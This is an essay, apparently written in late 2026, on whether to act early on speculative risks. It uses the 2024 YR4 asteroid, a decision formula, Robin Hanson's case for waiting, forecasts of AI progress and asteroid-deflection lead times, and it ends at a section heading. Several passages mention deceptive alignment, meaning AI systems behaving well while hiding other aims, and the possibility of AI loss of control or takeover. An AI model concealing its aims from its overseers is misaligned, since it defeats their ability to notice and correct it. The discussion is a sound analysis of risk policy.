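# Acting early on speculative risks: the "not enough time" argument and the case against it

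## What the argument claims and how to test it

The "not enough time" argument is a case for early action on speculative risks, meaning possible serious harms for which someone has an argument or a model but little direct evidence. Early action means acting before the evidence would settle whether such a risk is real. The argument is that people who wait for convincing evidence may get it too late for any response to work. Critics reply that there is usually time, that early measures often miss their target or do damage of their own, and that haste makes the science worse.

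The problem is familiar from public health and environmental policy. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) lists asbestos, AIDS from blood products, "mad cow" disease and climate change as cases where the science was, or had been, in doubt. At the time, estimates of climate damage a century ahead differed by a factor of 20. AI now raises the same problem, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". Governments can entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

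A recent asteroid gave an unusually clear example of the choice between acting early and waiting. The ATLAS telescope survey discovered 2024 YR4, which is about 60 metres across, on 27 December 2024. Its chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032 peaked at about 3% in February 2025 and fell to zero within days. Its chance of hitting the Moon then rose to about 4% and stayed there, because the asteroid had become too faint for telescopes on the ground. A lunar impact would not threaten the Earth, but it could throw debris into the space where satellites fly. *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (Wiegert, Brown and colleagues, 2025) estimates that satellites might meet as many small meteoroids late in 2032 as they normally do in several years, perhaps a decade. The probability of this was only about 1%, because the asteroid would also have to hit a part of the Moon from which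 more than a tenth of the escaping debris would reach the Earth.

*Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Barbee, Vavrina and colleagues, 2025) examined what space agencies could still do as of August 2025. Ground telescopes would pick the asteroid up again around June 2028 and would then most likely show whether it was going to hit. But the best launch dates for a scouting mission fell in late 2028, and a spacecraft that can rendezvous with an asteroid (match its course and stay beside it) typically takes at least five years to build. An impactor that smashes the asteroid into small fragments could launch as late as April 2032, so waiting would rule out some missions but not others. One plan started work on a scout and an impactor in the last months of 2025, with the chance of impact still at 4%. Another let the agencies wait until the James Webb Space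 Telescope had tried to find the asteroid in early 2026. The paper also suggested plans with "off-ramps", so that a programme could begin early and stop without waste if the threat went away.

The Webb telescope imaged asteroid 2024 YR4 on 18 and 26 February 2026. From those images, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues calculated in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) that it will pass about 22,900 km from the Moon's centre. Telescopes on the ground could not have observed it again for another two years, and according to the European Space Agency's notice *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026), astronomers had widely assumed that they would not see it before 2028.

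Waiting did no harm. But the chance of an impact was only 4%, so this was the likely outcome and doesn't show whether waiting was the right decision in August 2025. That depends on how much would have been lost by starting later if the asteroid had been on a collision course.

### The premises and their denials

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The harm may come before decisive evidence does, or so soon afterwards that the warning time is short. (Warning time is the time between convincing evidence of a danger and the point after which nobody can prevent the harm.)
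2. An effective response needs lead time, the time from the decision to start until the response works, and the lead time may be longer than the warning time.
3. The harm is irreversible: people cannot undo it, or can do so only at very high cost.
4. Acting now costs less than the expected loss, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability.

Therefore people should act now.

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) makes nearly this argument in its discussion of loss of control, the possibility that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control. If the risk is substantial, dealing with it will require a lot of technical research and institution-building in advance, and waiting until the risk is clear might not leave enough time. The claim is conditional, holding "at least" where AI progress is extremely rapid and where "deceptive alignment" is common, meaning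 that systems behave well while hiding other aims. Under these conditions, evidence of the risk would arrive later and there would be less time to act on it. The same passage says policymakers should also consider the costs of preparing and the possibility that the risk never materialises.

Opponents usually dispute only one or two of the premises. Some expect to see the danger coming. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) take this view of the more remote AI risks, such as novel dangers from superintelligence, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a statement of Google DeepMind's safety strategy. They argue that AI capabilities do not usually jump, so researchers will foresee those risks in time to develop countermeasures, provided that safety research speeds up along with everything else. They add that countermeasures are much easier to design once people know how the dangerous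 capability will arise. On that view, a late start may need less lead time than an early one and may also work better.

Yet the same strategy paper rejects "observe and mitigate" for severe harms whose causes Shah and colleagues can already foresee. The two positions are consistent because Shah and colleagues accept the argument only where they think the warning would come too late, as one would expect if the argument depends on facts about timing.

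Critics can challenge the appeal to irreversibility by arguing that society may be able to recover from the harm, or that the precaution may itself be hard to undo. Bengio and colleagues raise the second concern about entrenched measures. Some critics deny that anyone can compare the burden of a precaution with the expected loss. In 2024, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that estimating the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence is not meaningful, because no past data exist to calibrate the estimate (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025). The 4% estimate for the asteroid, by contrast, came from orbital mechanics and a record of observations, neither of which is available for a speculative risk.

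### Study, preparation and restriction

"Act now" can mean study, preparation or restriction. Study is finding out more about the risk, as when astronomers pointed the Webb telescope at the asteroid. Preparation is building the capacity to respond, such as starting work on an impactor before anyone knows whether it will be needed. Restriction is limiting the activity that people suspect of causing the harm. No human activity caused the asteroid threat, so there was nothing to restrict, which is one reason the case is less contentious than one about a pesticide or an AI model.

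All three appear in the AI debate, often supported by the same warning about delay. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) favours study, through mechanisms that "actively and frequently generate evidence". *Even if we can’t lower catastrophic risks now, we should do something* (2015), from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues for preparation. It answers people who think it too early to work on catastrophic risks by arguing that we should do something now so that we can do more later. An essay in Lawfare, a law and security outlet, goes further and defends restriction. It rejects a flexible wait-and-see policy on AI because meaningful limits might then come "far too late", and it supports early laws such as SB 1047, a California bill, vetoed by the governor, that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models.

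A good argument for studying a risk or preparing for it does not by itself justify restriction. If the risk proves unreal, a study has used little more than its budget and leaves some knowledge behind, while a restriction also deprives people of the restricted activity's benefits, and those losses fall largely on people who had no say in the matter. Someone can accept that the evidence may come too late and that a response takes years, and still conclude only that study or preparation should start.

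The dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy becomes much smaller once the three are separated. Casper and colleagues object to a high standard of proof because it can block the transparency rules that would produce the proof, and they want regulators to begin by seeking evidence. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, whose article they criticise most, reserve their high standard for "highly committal policy". The two positions are compatible on study and differ mostly on where commitment begins. A duty to disclose test results, for example, forbids no model but does impose costs on companies.

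### Principle 15

The best-known official statement of the idea is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It commits states to the "precautionary approach" in protecting the environment, "according to their capabilities". Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states must not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

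This modest rule excludes only one reason for delay, the lack of full certainty. People can still object that a measure would not work, that it costs too much, or that it would do as well in five years. The damage need only be serious *or* irreversible, so the rule also covers harms that people could repair. (A French law of 1995, which Gollier and colleagues quote, is narrower and refers to damage both large and irreversible.) Philosophers have proposed stronger and weaker versions of the precautionary principle, but nearly all of the difficulty in the Rio wording comes from the term "cost-effective", because a measure can be cost-effective compared with never acting and still be a worse choice than acting later.

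### The timing test

A small calculation can compare what early action wastes if the risk is not real with the added harm from delay if it is. Let *p* be the probability that the risk is real, *C* the cost of acting, and *D* the harm. Let *e* be the chance that early action prevents the harm, and *l* the chance that late action does.

Someone who acts now pays *C* whatever the truth is, and still suffers the harm if the risk is real and the action fails. The expected cost is

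C + p(1 − e)D.

Someone who waits pays nothing if the risk is unreal. If it is real, they learn so, pay *C* then, and suffer the harm if the late action fails. The expected cost is

p[C + (1 − l)D].

Early action is the better choice when its expected cost is the smaller, and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves

(1 − p)C < p(e − l)D.

The left side is the money wasted if the risk is unreal, weighted by the chance that it is unreal. The right side is the extra harm that early action prevents if the risk is real, weighted by the chance that it is real. Solving for *p* shows that, when *e* is larger than *l*, acting early is justified if *p* exceeds the threshold C/(C + (e − l)D).

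In this example, *C* = 10, *D* = 100 and *p* = 0.2. The numbers are invented, and only the chances of success change from row to row.

| Early action works (*e*) | Late action works (*l*) | Expected cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting | Threshold for *p* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 4 | 50% | Wait |
| 1 | 0.3 | 10 | 16 | 12.5% | Act |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 18 | 16 | 25% | Wait |

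If a late response works nine times in ten, waiting is clearly better. If it works only three times in ten, acting now is better, which is the case defenders of the argument have in mind. But if early action also becomes less reliable, say because nobody yet knows what form the danger will take, waiting is better again, even though a late response will probably fail. The argument therefore has to show that early action is better than late action by a wide enough margin, not just that later will be too late.

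The expected loss from never acting is 20 in every row, twice the cost of acting. So the requirement that action cost less than the expected loss is always met, but waiting is still better in two rows out of three. Premise 4 compares acting now with never acting, when the realistic alternative is usually to act later. I think this is the main gap in the argument as people usually put it.

How much a larger harm lowers the threshold depends on the difference between *e* and *l*. With *D* at 1,000, the first row's threshold drops from 50% to about 9%, and acting now becomes the better choice. If early action is no more likely to succeed than late action, no harm is large enough to justify acting early.

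The kind of action matters just as much. With *p* = 0.2 and *D* = 100 as before, suppose that a preparation costing 2 and a restriction costing 25 would each be certain to succeed if begun early, but would have a 0.3 chance of success if begun late. The threshold is about 3% for the preparation and 26% for the restriction, so the same evidence supports preparing early but not restricting early. Preparation can also weaken the case for restricting early. If it raises the chance that a late restriction works from 0.3 to 0.9, the threshold for restricting now rises from 26% to 71%.

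With a 4% chance of an asteroid impact, an early start was worthwhile only if it would have prevented extra harm of at least 24 times its cost. Counting only the 1% chance that much of the debris would reach the Earth, the figure is 99 times. Barbee and colleagues pointed out that a scouting mission would have been useful even if the asteroid missed the Moon. Less of its cost would then have been wasted, so it needed to prevent less harm to be worthwhile. Hindsight is a poor way to judge such bets. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) observed that when someone prepares for an event with a probability of 1% and it does not happen, the probability will often seem in retrospect to have been close to zero.

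The formula is a simple illustration that depends on several assumptions. It assumes that waiting reveals the truth at no cost. But the evidence may stay ambiguous, which would make waiting worth less than the formula implies. Barbee and colleagues allowed that even the 2028 observations might leave the Moon's odds somewhere between 0 and 1. The formula also assumes that early and late responses cost the same, although a crash programme may cost more and better technology may make a later response cheaper. It treats action as a single all-or-nothing choice, which leaves out plans that can be stopped partway and much of the option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. It assumes that late action is worth trying, which requires *lD* to be larger than *C*. If it is not, nobody will pay for a late response, and early action is better whenever *C* is less than *peD*. Finally,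 adding up expected costs treats a certain loss of 10 as equal to a one-in-ten chance of losing 100, though cautious people may not consider them equal.

The next sections cover warning time and then lead time, which together largely determine *l*. Later sections cover which early work has the best *e* when the deadline is unknown, the value of waiting to learn when harms or precautions are irreversible, and the full size of *C*. They then cover how haste affects the evidence behind *p*, how much weight a poorly supported *p* deserves, and acting in stages instead of making a single decision. The conclusion recombines these quantities.

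## Whether danger gives enough warning

The timing test depends heavily on how much warning a danger gives. If convincing evidence usually comes years before the harm is unavoidable, people who wait can still respond, and *l*, the chance that late action works, will be nearly as high as *e*, the chance that early action does. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued for years that dangers normally give this much warning and that AI probably will too.

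### Hanson's case for waiting

Hanson explained his position in *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview with AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. He expects AI to be a large part of the world one day and to deserve a good deal of effort then, but he objects to starting now. He argues that people will understand the problem better later and that money saved today will have grown by then, so anyone who wants to spend it early has to show that early effort has some special leverage.

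Hanson doubts that danger usually comes with too little warning, because most technical problems show up as small, frequent failures before they do great harm. Engineers could wait for real car crashes before working out how to deal with them, since each crash was local and killed few people. Designers sometimes study failures that have never happened, as when the builders of a nuclear plant check every pipe that might burst. But they have a specific design to examine, and nobody has one for an AI system that does not exist yet. Hanson grants that a few problems are different, because by the time anyone sees them it is too late. He thinks the big question about AI is what fraction of its problems will be of that kind.

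Hanson's essay *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) applies this reasoning to loss of control. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole firm or an army could do more damage before its owners cut off its supplies. But societies already know that danger from coups by human managers and generals, and he thinks the usual defences against coups are good enough. For accidents that hurt bystanders, he would rely on legal liability and insurance.

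The taxi example works because the failure is obvious and does little damage, and the firm has a strong incentive to fix it. Liability is a weaker safeguard against a catastrophe. No firm or insurer could pay for the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit deters firms much less than the size of the harm would warrant.

Hanson rejects most early preparation, including building a research field, but he accepts early study on a small scale because somebody has to know enough about a future problem to ask whether it is time to work on it. He told AI Impacts that a hundred people thinking about AI risk in general terms would probably be enough, and that even ten might be. He also suggested that it might be time to set up a tracking system so that people would know when to start.

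### Lumpiness and the yearly chance of arrival

Hanson thinks one argument for very early effort would succeed if its premises were true. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who once shared a blog with him, described a scenario nicknamed "foom", in which a single AI system suddenly goes from unremarkable to more powerful than everyone else on Earth. Nobody could predict when this would begin or influence the outcome once it had, so people would have to do their work beforehand. Since it might begin as soon as next year, they would have to start at once. Hanson replies that the scenario is very unlikely, because it needs progress to be far more "lumpy" than it has been.

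Lumpiness is the extent to which progress comes in a few large jumps instead of many small steps. Hanson measures it mainly by how often researchers cite each paper. Most papers get few citations, and the few most-cited papers account for a fairly small fraction of the total. He also points to records of the best locomotives since about 1800, which show speed and energy efficiency rising fairly smoothly, with the biggest jumps making up little of the overall gain. Large insights usually need many small ones before they work, which smooths progress further. The 2022 essay adds that jumps in narrow technologies average out over broad ones. Mental tasks are a broader category than energy or transport, so an insight that suddenly improved all mental tasks would have to be bigger than any past breakthrough in those fields.

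The citation evidence is weaker than it looks, because citations measure attention, which is only loosely related to how much the paper improves a machine. Hanson says that the distribution of citations is the same in every field and concedes that the fields may still differ "in some more fundamental sense". A measure that is the same in every field can't show whether AI is different. The locomotive record is better evidence because it tracks what the machines could do, though it covers only one kind of machine.

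Hanson also discussed AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. He recalled an analysis that found its performance was on trend for the computing power it used, although it looked like a jump by date. That supports his view of innovation but is less reassuring about warning time. People respond in calendar time, and if companies increase their computing power tenfold in a year, progress that is smooth relative to computing power can still arrive abruptly.

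Lumpiness matters so much because it changes the chance that human-level AI will arrive soon. Suppose it is on average 200 years away. If it will come in a single jump that is equally likely in any year, the chance of it arriving next year is 1 in 200, which Hanson agrees is high enough to justify doing something. If it needs a great many small advances, the average is still 200 years, but it will arrive perhaps 20 years earlier or later than that, and the chance of it arriving next year is practically zero.

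A simple model gives both of his answers. In it, human-level AI requires *n* advances, made one after another. Each takes 200/*n* years on average and has a constant chance of completion per year. The average total time is 200 years for any *n*, and the standard deviation, the typical spread around that average, is 200/√*n* years. The number of advances that researchers complete in 30 years follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.15*n*, and human-level AI arrives within that time if they complete at least *n*.

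| Advances needed (*n*) | Spread around the 200-year average | Chance of arrival within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 years | 13.9% |
| 2 | 141 years | 3.7% |
| 4 | 100 years | 0.3% |
| 100 | 20 years | practically zero |

The number of steps also affects the amount of warning. With one jump, the expected wait is still 200 years on the day before it happens. People who have counted ninety of a hundred steps, however, know that about 20 years remain.

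However, every row depends on the assumed 200-year average. If each of the hundred advances takes a fifth of a year instead of two years, progress is just as smooth, but human-level AI arrives in about 20 years. Small steps give warning only to people who know roughly how far there is to go and how fast the field is moving. Hanson's conclusion therefore requires both that progress is smooth and that human-level AI is a long way off.

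Hanson told AI Impacts that human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. AI researchers in surveys usually said 40 or 50 years, but Hanson distrusted those answers because the estimates were about twice as long when surveyors asked when most people would lose their jobs. Employers would presumably replace workers once computers could do everything more cheaply, so the two answers should have been close. He thought it more reliable to ask experienced researchers how far their own specialty had come toward human-level ability in the last 20 years. If they said a tenth of the way (a figure chosen here for illustration), the rest would take another 180 years at the same pace. Hanson said this projection holds only while the problems, tools, people and incentives stay much the same. If they change, "past experience is not relevant".

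### Sleepwalk bias

A second reason to expect enough time is that forecasters may underrate how hard other people will work to avoid a disaster. The philosopher Stefan Schubert proposed this in 2016 and called the tendency "sleepwalk bias". One of his examples is Marx, who expected the ruling classes to do too little to prevent a revolution. Many predictions of environmental collapse and exhausted resources likewise assumed that people would carry on as before. Another example is Y2K, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because older programs stored only the last two digits of the year. Programmers repaired the important systems in time.

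Schubert gave two causes for the bias: extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it, and people mix up predictions with warnings, so "this will happen unless we act" turns into "this will happen".

He claimed only that people sleepwalk into disaster less often than observers expect, and he allowed that other considerations might outweigh this one. He also thought it would be dangerous to use the idea as a reason to work less on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), because optimistic forecasts can be self-defeating, just as pessimistic ones can.

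Readers offered counterexamples, among them the Second World War, the destruction of major fisheries and climate change, all of which people saw coming. Others doubted whether the absence of nuclear war should count as a success, given how close it came several times. Any list of past disasters is also subject to a selection effect, because nobody would be alive to compile one that included human extinction. A fair test would check what followed a representative sample of past warnings, but this is hard to do.

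Y2K is a poor model for most speculative risks. Everyone knew the deadline to the day and understood the cause, and each company could repair its own machines and had good reason to. Y2K is also an odd argument for waiting, since the people who prevented the trouble took the warnings seriously and started before anything had failed. Sleepwalk bias is a good reason to lower a forecast of disaster, but a much weaker reason to delay preventive work, because the lower forecast assumes that people will do that work.

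### Why the warning may not work

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that people who plan to wait for clear signs before acting will never find the signs clear enough. He cited a 1960s experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Most people who sat alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when seated with two actors who ignored it. Smoke is good evidence of fire, but when a fire alarm sounds, everyone also knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky expected no event in AI to have that effect.

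He added that even the people closest to a breakthrough may think it is far off. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and the brothers flew in 1903. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran the first one.

These are two selected cases, and it is easy to find experts, including Hanson, who erred in the other direction. In 1983, as a physics student, he read about impressive new AI programs, concluded that machines would soon outthink people and left for Silicon Valley, where he spent nine years in AI research. He tells this story in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* to explain why he distrusts impressive AI demonstrations. But if experts err in both directions, that also counts against the tracking system he proposed, because it would rely on their judgements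 of how close each problem is to a solution.

Some harms do not show up in small failures. Asbestos causes cancer decades after people breathe it in. If an illness takes 30 years to appear and a government bans the substance as soon as the first cases emerge, people exposed before the ban will keep falling ill for another 30 years. Deceptive alignment in AI systems would also produce few of the visible accidents that Hanson's approach depends on. It is uncertain how common deceptive alignment will be, and the car-crash analogy cannot settle that.

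People can see a danger without agreeing to deal with it. Fisheries scientists could measure the decline in fish stocks, but each fleet still gained by catching more. In such cases, good evidence can be available for years, and the delay between the evidence and a decision shortens the useful warning time.

### Hanson's forecast and the evidence of 2026

We can now compare Hanson's two claims, that progress is smooth and that there is a long way to go, with several years of results. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which makes reasoning tests that are easy for people and hard for machines, launched *ARC-AGI-3*. It puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. At launch, people could solve all of them, while the best AI models scored under 1%. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard set-up, according to *Fable 5.2 is the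 New Bazooka* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same set-up and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

Progress in mathematics was even more sudden. In December 2026 djbinder, a writer on the forum LessWrong, reported in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. This was 16 times the pace of the previous record year, when four were resolved. Many of the results appeared together. Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #189* reported in October that OpenAI had released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems at once, using an average of about three hours of computing per question.

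Hanson's "at least a century" has not been disproved, since AI does not yet do everything that people do. But his 2019 claim that "we know we're not close" now looks badly wrong. The current debate ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, with later dates held mostly by people who expect present methods to fail. Hanson was probably wrong because his condition, that tools and incentives stay the same, did not hold. Companies began to spend vastly more on computing power, and the slow progress of earlier decades stopped being a guide.

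Hanson kept his forecast when language models first became famous. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written while GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were still making news, he put his median date for human-level AI at about 2150. He was "pretty sure" it would not come within thirty years, and he offered to bet on it. In April 2023, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* still held that very lumpy advances are rare and put the probability of a sudden takeover by an AI at much less than 1%. Both statements predate 2026, so they do not show what he makes of that year's results.

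His claim of smooth progress has held up better. A test score can jump while the ability behind it improves steadily. Suppose solving a puzzle takes ten correct moves in a row. A system that gets each move right 60% of the time solves 0.6% of such puzzles. At 80% it solves 11%, at 90% it solves 35%, and at 98% it solves 82%. The ARC tests are more complicated than that, but a rise from under 1% to 79% does not by itself show that anyone found a single great insight.

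The mathematical results may be partly an effect of this kind. Many famous open problems may be only slightly too hard for the best human mathematicians, so a system slightly better than them could solve a large number in a short time. OpenAI's decision to publish so many answers together also made progress look more sudden from outside than it may have been inside the company. Even so, 16 times the old record is a jump in what AI produces, and mathematicians had to deal with that jump regardless of how the underlying ability had changed.

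More direct evidence of a steady trend comes from METR, a research organisation that measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, using the time a human expert would need. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how a team from Wharton, the business school, modelled METR's data in early 2026 and predicted that growth would soon level off. The next AI model released showed no such slowdown. The essay compares this with forecasts of solar power, in which analysts predicted every year that growth would level off, but it continued each time.

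Even people who took the trend seriously got the date wrong. In 2020 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra published a forecast called Biological Anchors. She estimated how fast the computing power available for training AI was growing, adjusted for more efficient methods, and calculated when it would reach various guesses of what human-level AI needs. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her basic approach, because progress since then has come from computing power, but judges her central date, in the 2050s, about twenty years too late. An error that large would matter for almost any response. In January 2026 Cotra made new predictions for the year, and by 5 March she had written *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because her software engineering forecasts already seemed "much too conservative".

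Many others underestimated AI progress too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting political events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and a reader who had taken their "in six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done well. These results cover a short period of fast progress, which makes whoever was most optimistic at the start look good. Hanson could fairly answer that over the previous 70 years the optimists had usually been wrong.

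A few people did foresee the trend. In August 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote an essay about what 2026 would look like. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) calls the essay "frighteningly accurate". But nobody knew in 2021 that Kokotajlo was the forecaster to believe, and with many forecasters, someone was likely to come close.

On this evidence, the 2026 results are best described as a fairly steady trend that few people believed would continue, with some real jumps in what it produced. For the timing test, that is not much better than a sudden breakthrough, because warning time starts when the evidence convinces people who can act, and a smooth trend that most forecasters expect to flatten has not convinced them.

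Opinion about AI progress has been less steady than the progress itself. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls preparing to explain why everyone had become pessimistic about AI progress, but the mood reversed as he finished the research. In November, many forecasters brought their dates forward after a METR report. *Quickly, There's No Time* argues that they should have done so months earlier, because the AI companies had already been describing their internal pace. It discusses the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. The episode supports Yudkowsky's view that people discount evidence until others react to it. It is also some evidence against him, because a report from outside the companies changed many people's forecasts at once, much as an alarm would.

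### Slow adoption as a source of time

As fewer people doubt that capable AI is near, the disagreement has moved to what happens after it arrives. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who are relaxed about catastrophic risk now expect human-level AI soon but think it will change the physical world slowly. If they are right, society will get a warning after the technology arrives but before it does most of its harm.

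In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor made the main case that AI's dangers will give enough warning. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and the slower process of people and institutions changing how they work. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. Hospitals, banks and other places where mistakes have serious consequences adopt new tools even more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of AI's effects to spread over decades too, which would leave time to notice problems and correct them.

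This position is compatible with powerful AI, and its defenders have kept it through the progress of 2026. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect the speed of its effects to depend on how fast people and organisations change. They point to a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which fits the record in mathematics, where a computer can verify a proof. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that superintelligence follows. They want to reform institutions rather than simply wait, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

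In Persuasion's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Luis Garicano argues that AI may matter as much as the industrial revolution but that some things will still slow change. A new cancer drug, for example, will need years of clinical trials however quickly a machine invents it. Cotra asks people who hold this view how fast things would go if AI did all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. Past rates of adoption may be a poor guide in that case, because they date from a time when people had to do that work.

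Slow adoption is a good reason to expect warning of harms that grow with use, such as lost jobs or bad decisions in hospitals, but a much weaker one for harms that a single company or attacker could cause with a system nobody else has adopted. Code-breaking is an example, because an attacker does not have to wait for society to adopt the method, while the defence works only once banks, governments and websites have replaced their encryption. In early December 2026, three US agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, and eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, joined the government in urging a rapid move to encryption that quantum computers cannot break. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, took the news as a sign that AI will gain abilities people were not considering in advance.

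## How long an effective response takes

Replacing the world's encryption takes years, so even a clear warning can come too late. Ten years of warning is plenty if a response takes two years, but if it takes fifteen, people can finish only part of it in time.

Lead time has several parts. Researchers have to find a response, and some of their experiments cannot begin until others have finished. Somebody has to train the researchers, and later the engineers and inspectors, and somebody has to set up and fund the laboratories and agencies. Governments or companies must agree on who acts and who pays, and then somebody has to enforce the agreement. Even after everyone complies, the response may need time to take effect.

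The total time depends on which steps have to wait for others. If training takes four years, research eight, negotiations two, and replacing equipment five, the steps take 19 years when done one after another. If the negotiations take place during the research, the total falls to 17 years, and a bigger budget for the negotiators then saves no more time. More money shortens the lead time only if it speeds up the longest chain of dependent steps. This is one reason Toby Ord, whose account comes in the next section, favours starting such chains early.

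### Deflecting an asteroid

Starting late makes an asteroid harder to deflect, by an amount that can be calculated. A spacecraft can prevent an impact by slightly changing the asteroid's speed, so that it crosses the Earth's path before or after the Earth does. A common approximation puts the necessary change at 0.07 metres per second divided by the number of years left before the impact.

A forward push moves an asteroid into a larger orbit, which takes longer to complete, so the asteroid falls behind its old schedule. On a nearly circular orbit, it falls behind by three times the distance that the extra speed alone would have covered. Shifting it by one Earth radius (6,371 km) in one year (31.6 million seconds) therefore requires a speed change of 6,371,000 ÷ (3 × 31,600,000), or about 0.07 metres per second. If the push comes ten years ahead, about 0.007 metres per second is enough.

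A safe miss needs a margin of more than one Earth radius. The National Academies' *Mitigation*, a chapter written before any test on a real asteroid's orbit, uses 15,000 km and says a push of 1 centimetre per second would achieve roughly this in ten years. The approximation gives 9,500 km for the same push, which is within a factor of two. No single formula can be much more accurate, because asteroids' orbits differ so much. *Understanding What it Takes to Divert Asteroids* (Lu, 2019) reported that some asteroids need a push ten times larger than others.

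NASA tested the method in September 2022, when its DART spacecraft crashed into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits the larger Didymos. Cheng, Agrusa and colleagues (2023), in *Momentum Transfer from the DART Mission Kinetic Impact on Asteroid Dimorphos*, calculated that the collision slowed Dimorphos by 2.7 millimetres per second. Debris flying off the surface added to the push, making the total between 2.2 and 4.9 times what the spacecraft alone would have given, depending on Dimorphos's mass.

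According to the approximation, changing the speed of a lone asteroid as heavy as Dimorphos by 2.7 millimetres per second would shift it by one Earth radius in 26 years, and by 15,000 km in 59 years. DART changed the orbit of Dimorphos around Didymos, but it changed the pair's path around the Sun far less. Smaller asteroids are much easier to move. An asteroid 60 metres across has about a sixteenth of the mass of Dimorphos, which is about 150 metres across, if their densities are the same. The same impact would shift the smaller asteroid by an Earth radius in about 20 months, if it did not break up.

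The longer a mission to deflect an asteroid is delayed, the harder the push has to be, because building the spacecraft and flying it there already take up time in which the push could have been working. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, the impact is 15 years away, and building and flying the spacecraft take seven years.

| Years of waiting before the start | Years left for the push to work | Change of speed needed |
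|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 9 mm/s |
| 2 | 6 | 12 mm/s |
| 4 | 4 | 18 mm/s |
| 6 | 2 | 35 mm/s |
| 7 | 1 | 70 mm/s |
| 8 | 0 | Too late |

Waiting for the first two years increases the required push by only a third. Later, waiting one more year doubles it, and after that no push is large enough. So *l*, the chance that late action works, can stay high for quite a while and then drop quickly.

For some asteroids, deflection becomes much harder long before the impact. *Keyholes* are small regions of space near the Earth where its gravity would bend a passing asteroid onto a path that hits the Earth years later. In 2006, astronomers thought that the asteroid Apophis might pass through one in 2029 and hit the Earth in 2036, a possibility they have since ruled out. *Threat Mitigation*, a paper from that year, estimated that a deflection after the 2029 flyby would need a push 100,000 times as large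 as one before 2020.

Preparation can shorten the lead time even if no one launches a mission. *Asteroid Impacts and Modern Civilization* (Harris, Boslough and colleagues, 2015) described an American and European plan to hit the moon of an asteroid as a concept under study, and DART hit Dimorphos seven years later. The next such spacecraft should take less time because engineers have now built one. Nuclear devices may be the only option when the asteroid is large and the warning is short, but the National Academies committee thought that building the container and fuse in under a year would be very hard. Designing and testing these parts beforehand might cut the time from decision to launch by a factor of as much as 100.

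### Asteroid 2024 YR4 in early 2025

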